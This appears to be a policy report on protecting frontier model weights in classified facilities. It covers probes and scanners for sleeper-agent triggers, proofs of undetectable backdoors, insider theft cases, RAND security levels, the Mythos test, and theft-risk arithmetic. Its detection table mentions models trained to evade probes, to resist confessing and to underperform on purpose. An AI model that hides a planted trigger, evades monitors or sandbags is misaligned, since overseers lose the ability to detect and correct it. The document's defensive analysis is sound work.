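Some methods target hidden triggers directly. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the models that wrote unsafe code in certain years. They built a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a score, from little more than how that activity differed between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. More than 99% of the time, the probe gave a higher score to a prompt that triggered the bad behavior than to a harmless one.

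A custodian could run a probe like this on every prompt, which is probably the most practical benefit of access to the weights. Evaluators would not have to guess the trigger beforehand, because the probe could raise an alarm when the trigger appeared. The probe has two serious limits. The researchers planted the behavior themselves and warned that it might be unusually easy to detect inside the model. A saboteur who expected a probe could also train the model to evade it.

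*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers designed to recover triggers before a model goes into service. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner makes the model repeat fragments of its training text, then checks whether any fragment causes the unusual internal patterns that triggers tend to produce. It needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behavior. The researchers tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion weights and found that it works best when the trigger always produces much the same response. A trigger that made a model write slightly worse code, in different ways each time, would be harder to catch.

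Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can use a digital signature scheme to hide a trigger in a classifier. Unless someone breaks the signature scheme, no practical number of queries will find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. They also proved that, for some simple kinds of model, the trigger stays hidden even from someone who can read all the weights. This second proof rules out a scanner that works on every possible model, but it doesn't cover large language models, so it doesn't rule out finding a trigger in Claude or ChatGPT.

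| Method | What it needs | What it finds best | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that imitate real work | Ability to ask questions | Common errors and refusals | The trigger never comes up |
| Comparison with the previous version | Both versions | New behavior | Both contain the same fault, or there are too many harmless differences |
| AI investigators | Ability to ask questions; weights sometimes help | General tendencies | The model has strong training against confessing |
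| Probes on internal activity | Weights or a custodian's help | A trigger at the moment it acts | False alarms, or a model trained to evade the probe |
| Trigger scanners | Weights | Triggers with a fixed response | Varied or subtle responses |
| Further training | Weights and permission | Deliberately poor performance | Honest models improve too |
| Search of the training data | The developer's cooperation | The origin of a behavior | The developer removes the evidence |

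In practice, an agency's access to the weights is less useful than it appears in the table. If Amazon or Microsoft runs the servers, the company's staff have to install the tools for examining the weights or provide a copy. A commercial licence may forbid the examination, and on a system with confidential computing, only an approved program can carry it out. The specialists also need clearances, spare chips and experience with a model whose design the developer keeps secret. Many leading experts work for the developers, and an agency that suspects Anthropic would rely partly on methods Anthropic invented.

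Finding strange behavior in a model would not prove sabotage, because training can accidentally cause faults that look exactly like planted ones from the outside. The training data and the developer's internal records would be the best evidence of intent, and an agency cannot get either from the weights.

Agencies can reduce the damage from a fault they miss by having a different company's model check important work, requiring a person to approve consequential actions, and trying a new version on minor tasks first. They can also keep the previous version ready as a backup, though this leaves another complete set of weights on the network for someone to steal.

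## How well classified facilities have kept digital secrets

An agency that keeps an old model as a backup relies on the building, the network and the staff to protect it from theft. Classified facilities have guarded digital secrets for decades, and some of their worst failures are public, so there is evidence of how their defenses break down.

### What a classified site adds

A large commercial data centre already has guards, cameras, locked cages and background checks. A classified region adds isolation from the internet and stricter rules for the people inside.

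| Measure | Attack it mainly stops | Attack it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No route to the internet | A hacker abroad who logs in with a stolen password and downloads the file | Theft on a drive; malicious software that arrives with legitimate files; an intruder on a connected classified network |
| Cleared staff | Recruits with obvious foreign ties, large debts or a criminal record | An employee who changes sides after the check, or who copies the file on a manager's orders |
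| Guarded rooms without phones | A stranger who reaches the servers; photographs of a screen | A technician with permission to be there |
| Controlled removable media | Copying by ordinary users | Copying by the few people whose job is to write files to drives |
| Audit logs | Repeated or clumsy copying, if somebody reads the logs | A single copy that looks like a backup; an administrator who can edit the logs |

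The lack of an internet connection makes the biggest difference. A developer that sells access to its model has to accept requests over the internet, so anyone who finds a flaw in the software that receives them can try to exploit it remotely. The same flaw in a top-secret cloud region is useful only to someone who is already on the network or can get malicious code carried into it.

Only cleared US citizens may administer secret clouds, which closes a security gap that existed in Defense Department clouds below the secret level. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain those lower-level clouds. They passed their commands to American "digital escorts", who often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft then stopped using China-based engineers for this work.

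Controls on removable drives are harder to apply consistently at an air-gapped site than at an ordinary one. A commercial data centre can ban the drives completely, but a classified one needs staff to carry in updates, scan them and sometimes carry approved files out. These staff have the drives they would need to steal data and a legitimate reason to carry them.

### RAND's five levels

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed the scale that Google DeepMind and others now use for the security of model weights. They identified 38 ways to steal a model, including bribery, hacking and tampering with hardware, and defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a system should be able to withstand.

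| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
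| 5 | One of the most capable services on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

For level 5, the RAND team wanted completely isolated networks, physical limits on how much data can leave them, and new hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights. They expected this to take years and to need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since been working out what level 5 would require in practice, especially the parts that take a long time to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The cheap attacks on protected memory published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that hardware able to protect weights during use is still some way off.

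A classified region already has an isolated network, one of the hardest parts of level 5 for a commercial developer. It probably also has better guards and staff checks than most developers. But governments did not design these regions specifically to protect model weights. A region may have no cap on outgoing data, keep dozens of copies of the weights, and load them unencrypted on ordinary servers.

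A region's security level can differ a great deal between routes of attack, and an attacker can choose the weakest. A well-run region may reach level 4 against a foreign intelligence service working remotely, but it may not reach level 3 against insiders if one administrator can copy the weights without a second person's approval. Overall, level 3 is a reasonable guess for a typical region, and level 4 for a good one with confidential computing. No public evidence supports rating a region at level 5.

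This is a guess because the facts needed to check it are secret. An outsider cannot find out how many people can reach the weights, how much data can leave in a day, how quickly staff install security updates or where the chips have been. The authorizing official sees some of this in the security assessment, but the developer may not. The authorization doesn't correspond to a RAND level, because the official judges the danger to government data.

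### Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing thousands of documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The documents came from DevLAN, a closed network where the agency's programmers wrote and stored the tools.

A CIA task force finished a review of the theft that October, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version in 2020. The task force concluded that an employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016. The range is so wide because the network kept too few records for investigators to tell what the employee took.

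The CIA had failed at basic security. Users shared administrator passwords, controls on removable drives were ineffective, and old data stayed available indefinitely. The agency had not put most of its sensitive tools in separate compartments or monitored what users did on the network. It learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force acknowledged that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known.

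A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft in 2022. Prosecutors said he quarrelled with colleagues, got back into the system after managers took away his administrator rights, and copied backup files. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images.

A one-terabyte weights file is well within the range of what Schulte may have taken, and the upper estimate equals 34 such files. The size of the file therefore offers little protection from an insider with a drive. A cloud company also routinely backs up the weights, and a thief can copy a backup without touching the server that runs the model.

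The CIA had protected the folder holding the finished versions of the tools better than the rest, and the task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have it. Guarding one folder is easier than guarding a whole development network that programmers need every day. A weights file is more like the folder, because only a few administrators need to open it and analysts never do.

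### The Shadow Brokers

The NSA lost some of its own hacking tools at about the same time. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish and sell them online. Its April 2017 release included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A month later the WannaCry attack, which the US government attributed to North Korea, used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals had to cancel appointments and turn patients away.

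The US government has never explained publicly how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's hacking tools. Someone on the agency's staff may have taken them, or an NSA hacker may have left them on an outside computer during an operation. The files in the first release dated from 2013 or earlier, so the thieves may have had them for three years before the public knew.

Someone may have left the NSA's hacking tools on an outside computer, but that risk matters less for model weights. A hacking tool has to leave the NSA's network to be useful, and its target can sometimes capture it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published them, perhaps after observing an attack. A model runs inside the facility and only its answers leave, unless it is on a portable device used in the field.

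Recovering from a theft of model weights would be harder than recovering from the theft of a hacking tool like EternalBlue, because no one can issue a fix that stops a stolen model from working. Microsoft issued a fix for the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the tool became public, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the fix protected every computer that installed it from that tool.

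Investigators looking for the source of the leak also found Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking secret material home for about two decades. Prosecutors said he had some 50 terabytes of data, along with paper documents, in his house, shed and car. That much data, the equivalent of 50 weights files, may have passed the guards before anybody noticed. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping one document and received nine years in prison. Prosecutors never showed that he had given anything to the Shadow Brokers or anyone else.

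### An infected drive

Malicious software has also crossed an air gap into American classified networks. In 2008 somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. The program on it, later known as Agent.btz, copied itself between drives and computers until it reached the secret network and a top-secret one. An NSA team discovered it when a copy on the secret network tried to contact its controllers over the internet.

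That attempt failed because there was no connection. But the program could also collect information on a drive, to be sent out when somebody plugged the drive into a connected computer. It is not publicly known whether any secrets got out this way. The Pentagon banned removable drives for more than a year and spent about 14 months cleaning its networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, wrote in 2010 that it was the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

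Attackers usually use USB drives to get malicious software across an air gap. In 2021 the security company ESET compared 17 sets of malicious software that attackers had built over 15 years to target air-gapped networks, and found that all of them used USB drives.

A program like Agent.btz would have had trouble stealing a modern model in 2008. At four gigabytes per drive, moving a terabyte would have taken 250 trips. A single portable drive can now hold the whole model, but a program that filled it would probably attract attention at a site that inspects what leaves. A decryption key is a more realistic target because it fits unnoticed on any drive.

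### System administrators

Edward Snowden was a contract system administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii, and his duties included moving sensitive documents to safer places on the network. When he copied large numbers of them for himself in 2012 and 2013, much of the activity looked like his normal work. A U.S. House committee later put the total at 1.5 million documents. The NSA worked out how much he had copied only after he had left the country, and it was never certain which files he had taken with him.

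The NSA responded with rules that would suit model weights well. It began to require two people for some sensitive tasks, such as copying data to a removable drive, and its director, Keith Alexander, said it would eliminate about 90% of its system administrators by automating their work. But in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not consistently locked its server racks or meaningfully reduced the number of people with special access.

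A more recent leak also involved a computer technician, Jack Teixeira, who maintained systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He posted top-secret reports on the chat service Discord, first as typed text and then as photographs of printouts. Supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and told him to stop, but he kept his access. He was arrested in April 2023, months after the warnings, and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

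A terabyte of model weights is too large to photograph, though a decryption key would fit in one picture. Teixeira's case is more useful as evidence about supervision. The government had spent the ten years since Snowden improving its insider-threat programmes, yet nobody cut off Teixeira's access despite the warning signs.

In all four of these insider cases, the thief already had a clearance, and three of the thieves had privileged access to computer systems at some point. Administrators of a model server have the same kind of access, so a custodian's best protection is to have few of them and make them work in pairs.

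### Why the known cases give no failure rate

These cases do not show that classified facilities usually fail. Agencies do not announce thefts they prevent, and outsiders do not know how many attempts there have been. Thousands of secret networks may have gone for decades without losing anything important.

The known cases may also leave out the thefts that matter most for weights. The public learned about Vault 7, the NSA tools, Snowden and Teixeira because somebody published the material. A foreign intelligence service that stole a frontier model would use it quietly, so its best operations would be missing from any public list. Successful defenses are also secret, so there is no way to tell whether they outnumber the worst failures.

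The cases are better evidence of how breaches happen. Most involved insiders or removable drives. None is known to have begun with a hacker breaking directly into a classified network from the internet, which suggests that the air gap prevents such attacks.

### Mythos on classified systems

In June 2026 Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's restricted model Mythos had needed only hours, not weeks, to break into "almost all of our classified systems". Warner gave General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as the source of the claim. Warner's remark cast doubt on whether the networks behind the air gap could resist an attacker who got inside.

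The setting was unlikely for such a disclosure. *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee's hearing notice, describes an open session on 11 June about innovation and affordability. The four witnesses came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now. None represented the NSA or Anthropic, so the claim was secondhand and no witness was well placed to correct it.

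Warner was also making a political argument for compulsory testing, and a frightening example helped that case. In a longer quotation on the blog Virtual Uncle, the senator thanks God that the company was Anthropic and warns against relying on voluntary testing if a "less ethical CEO" built the next such tool.

Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, published in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together under Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding flaws in critical software. The model identified some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

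After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to reach the vulnerable system, exploit the flaw without being detected, and move from there to the system holding the sensitive data. Warner described a completed break-in, while the official described at least the first step, finding flaws. Both accounts could be accurate if Mythos found flaws within hours and human testers then exploited some of them, but the public evidence firmly supports only the official's version.

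The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) emphasised that this was a test, not an intrusion by outsiders, after social media posts claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, the NSA itself used Mythos in a "red team" exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Shashank Joshi, the Economist journalist whose article spread Warner's words, wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out those caveats.

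The most important of these conditions is where the testers started, which neither Warner nor the official described. They may have given Mythos the software's source code, an ordinary user's account on a live network, or an administrator's help. If Mythos started with an analyst's account and gained control of the servers, an analyst who can normally only question a model might be able to reach its weights. If Mythos only read source code, the test shows that the software has flaws but gives much less evidence of whether anyone could exploit them.

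That same month, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply. The NSA lost its access to Mythos as well, according to *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), an article from the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS. If Anthropic's evidence about Claude in the California case also holds for Mythos, the company could not have withdrawn a copy running behind an air gap, so at least some of the NSA's use probably ran on machines outside its classified networks. The testers may have taken software or system descriptions out to the model, or rebuilt parts of the classified systems elsewhere. They could also have had a second copy inside the classified networks.

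It is also unclear which systems Warner meant by "almost all". TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says that the NSA, reportedly one of about 40 organisations with early access, first tried Mythos on its own systems and later used it to look for flaws in Microsoft's. The test may not have included the secret clouds that hold other companies' weights.

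Several experts thought people were overreacting. Jake Williams, an IANS adviser, pointed out that an attacker has to get on the network before any flaw in it is useful. Adrian Sanabria, another IANS adviser, had seen considerable evidence that Mythos finds significant problems only when an expert directs it. SecurityWeek reported that more than 100 cybersecurity specialists had asked the administration in a letter to lift its restrictions, calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

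Williams's objection is right about remote hackers. It is weaker for insiders, who are already on the network and have caused most of the known losses, and for malicious software that arrives on a drive. Sanabria's point is not very reassuring when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, which has plenty of experts. If the letter's signatories are right that other models are about as good as Mythos, adversaries probably have similar tools. The signatories wanted the restrictions lifted, so they had a reason to play down what was special about Mythos, but not to exaggerate what its competitors could do.

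Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* describes a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team with off-the-shelf equipment got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously degrade military command and control. The speed of such attacks seems to be new. A search for weaknesses that once took a skilled team weeks may now take hours, and an attacker can repeat it every time the software changes.

Classified networks run much of the same software as other networks, but its flaws take longer to fix there. Patches can also go wrong. In November 2026 the NSA's classified communications network suffered an outage, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked to efforts to patch PHP, software commonly used to run websites. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, reported that the network seemed to be working again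 by 20 November. An outage like this may tempt administrators to delay the next patch, which gives attackers who know of the flaw more time to exploit it.

Aaron Turner, a third IANS adviser, recommended dividing classified networks into smaller segments and putting the systems that are hardest to update in "extreme isolation". For model weights, that would mean a separate segment that accepts questions from the integrator's application and returns only text. An intruder who took over an analyst's workstation would have to break through another barrier to reach the weights, and would still have to get a terabyte of data out of the building.

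### The developers' own record

No one is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, but not into the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, who learned of the breach from The New York Times more than a year later.

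Google's best-known loss was to an insider, the engineer Linwei Ding, who copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account over about a year, starting in 2022. Ding pasted text into a notes program and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid Google's monitoring. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. This method would not work for weights, because a terabyte of numbers is too large to paste into a notes program, but the case shows that a wealthy company with a large security team can miss an employee's theft for months.

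On this record, the developers look better than the CIA and NSA, which lost some of their most valuable files. The comparison is unfair to the agencies because foreign spies have been trying to steal their secrets for decades, whereas model weights became a major target only a few years ago. Both records could also be missing thefts, since a state that had stolen files or a model would have no reason to announce it.

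Researchers at a developer train models, examine them and run experiments, so many people and programs have some access to the weights. In a classified region, an agency mostly uses a finished model to answer questions. A custodian can therefore let only a handful of administrators access the weights without disrupting work, unless the agency also wants to fine-tune the model there.

The cloud companies that act as custodians have had serious failures in their commercial systems. In 2023 Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials, taking about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The key dated from 2016 and Microsoft should already have retired it. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had got it. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and criticised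 the company's security culture. The case shows how much access a single key can give a thief, but not that Microsoft's classified clouds are equally weak, since they are separate and have stricter rules.

Two leaks of model weights began with people outside the developer. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly. In January 2024 a model belonging to the French developer Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both companies had shared these models fairly freely, with far weaker protection than a top-secret region would give. Mistral had watermarked the leaked copy, which may have helped it identify the customer, but people had already downloaded the file by then.

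## Whether a classified copy lowers or raises the risk of theft

A classified cloud region may well be harder to steal from than a developer's own data centres. But when Microsoft or Amazon installs a model there, the commercial copies stay where they were, so a thief has an extra target and needs to steal only one copy.

### A calculation with two kinds of site

Suppose that within a year, thieves have a probability p of stealing the weights from the commercial sites and q of stealing them from one classified site. If the two thefts are independent, the chance that neither happens is (1 − p)(1 − q), so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

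If the chance of theft within a year is p = 10% at the commercial sites and q = 1% at the classified site, the chance that no theft occurs at either is 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1%. The classified copy therefore raises the total chance of theft from 10% to 10.9%, even though the risk at its site is a tenth of the risk at the commercial ones. Both values are only illustrations, because the public record gives no failure rate for either kind of site.

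If the model exists only in the classified facility, the total risk of theft is 1%. Moving a model there can therefore lower the risk, while keeping the original and adding a copy there can raise it, even when the building, the guards and the software are the same.

A classified copy could also reduce the total risk if the deployment brings the developer help with protecting its commercial copies. To bring the total below the original 10%, p has to fall below 1 − 0.90/0.99, or about 9.1%, so the help must prevent about one in eleven of the commercial thefts that would otherwise happen. With copies at four classified sites instead of one, p would have to fall below 6.3%, and the help would have to prevent more than a third of those thefts.

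| Illustrative case | p | q | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial copies only | 10% | none | 10% |
| One classified copy added | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Copies added at four classified sites | 10% | 1% each | 13.5% |
| One classified copy added, with some help for the developer | 9% | 1% | 9.9% |
| Model held only at one classified site | none | 1% | 1% |

The help counts in favour of a classified deployment only if the developer would not have received it otherwise, and recent events suggest that developers often would. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The private conversations with the administration began in the summer, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude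 from its networks. Anthropic and the NSA could evidently work together on a serious security problem during a dispute over classified deployment.

### Moving a model instead of copying it

A company that sells access to a model can't move it entirely into a top-secret cloud, because customers could no longer reach it, so relocation is realistic only for models that developers don't sell. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that companies use their most capable models internally first and never release some of them. They may keep a model back because criminals could misuse it, or because they want it to speed up their own research. In the second case, the company's researchers would need clearances and would have to work inside the facility, which would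 cancel much of the gain in speed.

A model can also be stolen before it is moved. If the risk of theft from the developer's machines is 10% a year, a model that spends one month there first faces a risk of about 0.9% in that month. That is almost as much as a whole year in the classified facility, and it raises the first year's total from 1% to about 1.8%. The developer also has to delete its backups and the intermediate versions it saved during training. If it misses one, a copy remains outside the classified facility.

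Training the model inside a classified facility from the beginning avoids the early exposure. But the 1% applied to a finished model that a handful of administrators look after. Many more people and programs need access to the weights during training, so q would rise. If q reached 10%, the move would not lower the risk of theft.

Relocation also protects only what the developer moves. In VandeHei's account, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' mathematical work and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. Some of that work is in researchers' notes and heads, so a thief may not need the weights to get it.

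### Shared suppliers and stronger spies

The risks of theft for the commercial and classified copies of Claude are unlikely to be independent. Amazon hosts both copies, and the two sites probably share much of their software, so one flaw or one compromised supplier could expose both.

For fixed values of p and q, this makes the extra copy less dangerous. The chance of at least one theft is p + q minus the chance of both. If whoever steals the classified copy always steals a commercial one too, the extra copy adds no risk and the total stays at 10%. Similarly, if four classified sites that one company runs with the same tools tend to fail together, the total is between 10.9% and 13.5%.

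But p and q may not stay fixed. A classified deployment brings in integrators, subcontractors and staff who need to know how the model works, and some of what they learn could help a thief reach the developer's own systems. Jam Kraprayoon, another IAPS researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, estimates that small contractors make up roughly 80% of the US defense industrial base. Many cannot defend themselves against states, and Chinese groups have used them to reach larger targets. If the new connections raised p from 10% to 11%, the total risk would be 11.9%, with more than half of the increase coming from the commercial side.

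A classified copy adds risk mainly by exposing the weights to people who could not have stolen the commercial copy, such as a dishonest administrator in the classified region. It adds little risk from a foreign intelligence service that can already steal the weights from the developer, since the classified copy is a harder target.

The value of q also depends on who is attacking. Criminals will rarely get near a top-secret network, but the most capable intelligence services try to enter such networks whether or not they hold a model. War on the Rocks (2025) names Russia as well as China among the states that could steal American AI secrets. A service that is already inside to read reports could take the weights too. At q = 5%, one classified copy raises the total risk of theft to 14.5%.

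Perhaps q would not rise that far, because a spy who has secretly been reading another government's intelligence has a lot to lose, and copying a terabyte could expose the operation. Some services would probably leave the weights alone and keep reading. They would be less likely to hold back as the models became more valuable, or if the spy could take the file by copying a routine backup.

### Not every theft does the same harm

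The calculation so far counts all thefts equally. To compare their harm, let the theft of the current commercial version, noticed soon afterwards, do one unit of harm. At p = 10%, the expected harm from the commercial copies is 0.10 units a year. A classified copy with q = 1% adds about 0.01 if its theft would be just as harmful. (This ignores the small chance that thieves take both, in which case the second copy would add little.)

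An undetected theft is worse than a detected one because neither the developer nor the government knows to react. If going undetected triples the harm, the classified copy adds 0.03 units of expected harm instead of 0.01, and accounts for almost a quarter of the total but only about a tenth of the expected thefts. Thefts from a developer can also go unnoticed, so the effect depends on how much more often this happens at a classified site. The developer can see little of what happens there, which suggests that the difference could be large, at least from the developer's point of view.

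An older copy, however, is worth less to a thief. If the classified version is a year behind and worth half as much, the 0.03 falls to 0.015. Delivery times have now fallen to a few weeks, so the real reduction is probably smaller, especially for a spy who wants to attack the government's own system.

Versions that refuse less, such as Claude Gov, may be worth more to a thief, but how much more depends on who the thief is. An intelligence service with competent engineers can fine-tune most refusals away, so a ready-made version only saves it some work. A criminal group without that skill gains much more, though it is also much less likely to break into a classified region.

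These adjustments could easily cancel out or multiply to a factor of five, and the public evidence does not establish the size of any of them. Only very large adjustments would reverse the comparison between copying a model and moving it. Even at five units of harm per theft, the expected harm from a model held only in the classified facility would be 0.05, half that of the commercial copies.

### The argument for state protection

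Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on security levels, makes the fullest case for government facilities in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo argues that companies will not buy enough security on their own because they bear only part of the damage from a theft or sabotage. For example, if a foreign state plants a back door in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't fall. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't.

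Nevo wants the government to develop the necessary buildings, hardware and staff checks now, because they take years, and to decide later how widely to use them. The plan starts with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them. These sites would serve government clients and provide "emergency" hosting for models that turn out to be critical after training. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

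Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority operation by the most capable states, so his essay does not imply that today's classified clouds are secure enough. He also lists additional, less secure copies among the ways attackers get around a system's main defenses. By his reasoning, a pilot site that serves government clients while the developer keeps its copies would reduce the risk of theft only if it also improved the developer's security.

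Some of Nevo's other proposals could lower p at the developer's own sites without moving the weights. One is for the government to share its technology against tampering and against the signals that electronic equipment gives off, some of which it has been reluctant to share. War on the Rocks describes an attack that reconstructs the design of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. A design is much less than a full set of weights, but the example shows why a developer might want such technology. Nevo also proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA run quarterly test attacks on important AI systems, including some in which the attackers start with an employee's login.

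*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, 30 November 2026) similarly argues that Washington must treat the security of the frontier labs as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies as a business decision. Protecting the companies does not require another copy of the weights. If developers are easier to rob than classified facilities, it would also help most where the risk is now highest.

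### The argument against concentrating control

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects to how much power the executive branch has already acquired over frontier models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing the model more widely. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such models but declined to publish it.

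Conner worries that a president could secretly demand changes to what a model says, hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give a friendly political party early access before an election. He does not claim that any of this has happened. He accepts that the government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to set the rules, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional power to overrule the president.

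His argument is about who decides on a model's release, not where the weights should be kept. But government custody would add to the problem he describes. The administration needed a legal instrument to take Mythos away from the public, and Anthropic could at least challenge that instrument. If the only copy were in a government building, officials could withhold the model without one.

Outside scrutiny would suffer too. Theo Bearman, also quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, points out that the government's new process for testing models has no apparent role for independent evaluators, and he doubts that government staff alone can keep up with the number of new models. Researchers without clearances could not examine a model that existed only in a classified facility. If the facility held just an extra copy, they could still study the commercial version, but not any changes the developer had made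 for the government.

Relocation therefore protects better against theft than duplication does, but it raises more concern about power. Nevo and Conner disagree largely about which danger is worse. Nevo's plan to run the facilities with private partners partly addresses Conner's objection, but the government would still own the buildings. For that reason, protecting developers where they are looks better than relocation as a general policy, with government facilities reserved for a model whose theft would be catastrophic. Even then, someone outside the executive branch would need the right to inspect it.

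*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes inspecting models at the developer. The government would sort models into hazard levels, as it does with nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, and independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff work inside weapons factories. This would create no new copy of the weights, but the examiners would be insiders, so they could raise p slightly unless the company limited them to reading records and running tests.

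### Government access to unreleased models

Government testing could add copies of the newest models well before any formal classified deployment. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary programme for models with advanced hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the programme, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier outline would have allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

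The order does not specify whether "access" includes the weights. It requires suitable terms on cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which would matter most if the developer handed over the weights but would also make sense for an online account. It also states that the programme creates no mandatory licence, though Conner thinks the export controls have made that statement meaningless.

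The details could be in the unpublished framework. In October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Lawmakers had already attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach in August (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026).

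The NSA is central to the programme. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted "access to all the models", but he did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Bennet (2026), in *Tim Kosiba*, lists three forms that access could take. The NSA might use a service that the company hosts, which adds no copy of the weights. It might install the model in an environment the government controls, which adds one. Or it might use the model to test the security of classified networks, which could involve either arrangement.

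The order also calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. If the test questions are secret, the NSA cannot send them to an ordinary commercial server. It would need either a cleared server at the developer's site or a copy of the weights on its own network, so classified testing gives the agency some reason to add copies.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also states that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, and that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. The announcement does not say whether developers deliver the weights or host the models themselves.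 If they deliver the weights, the test copy could be newer than any model on sale and refuse fewer requests, which would make it unusually valuable to a thief.

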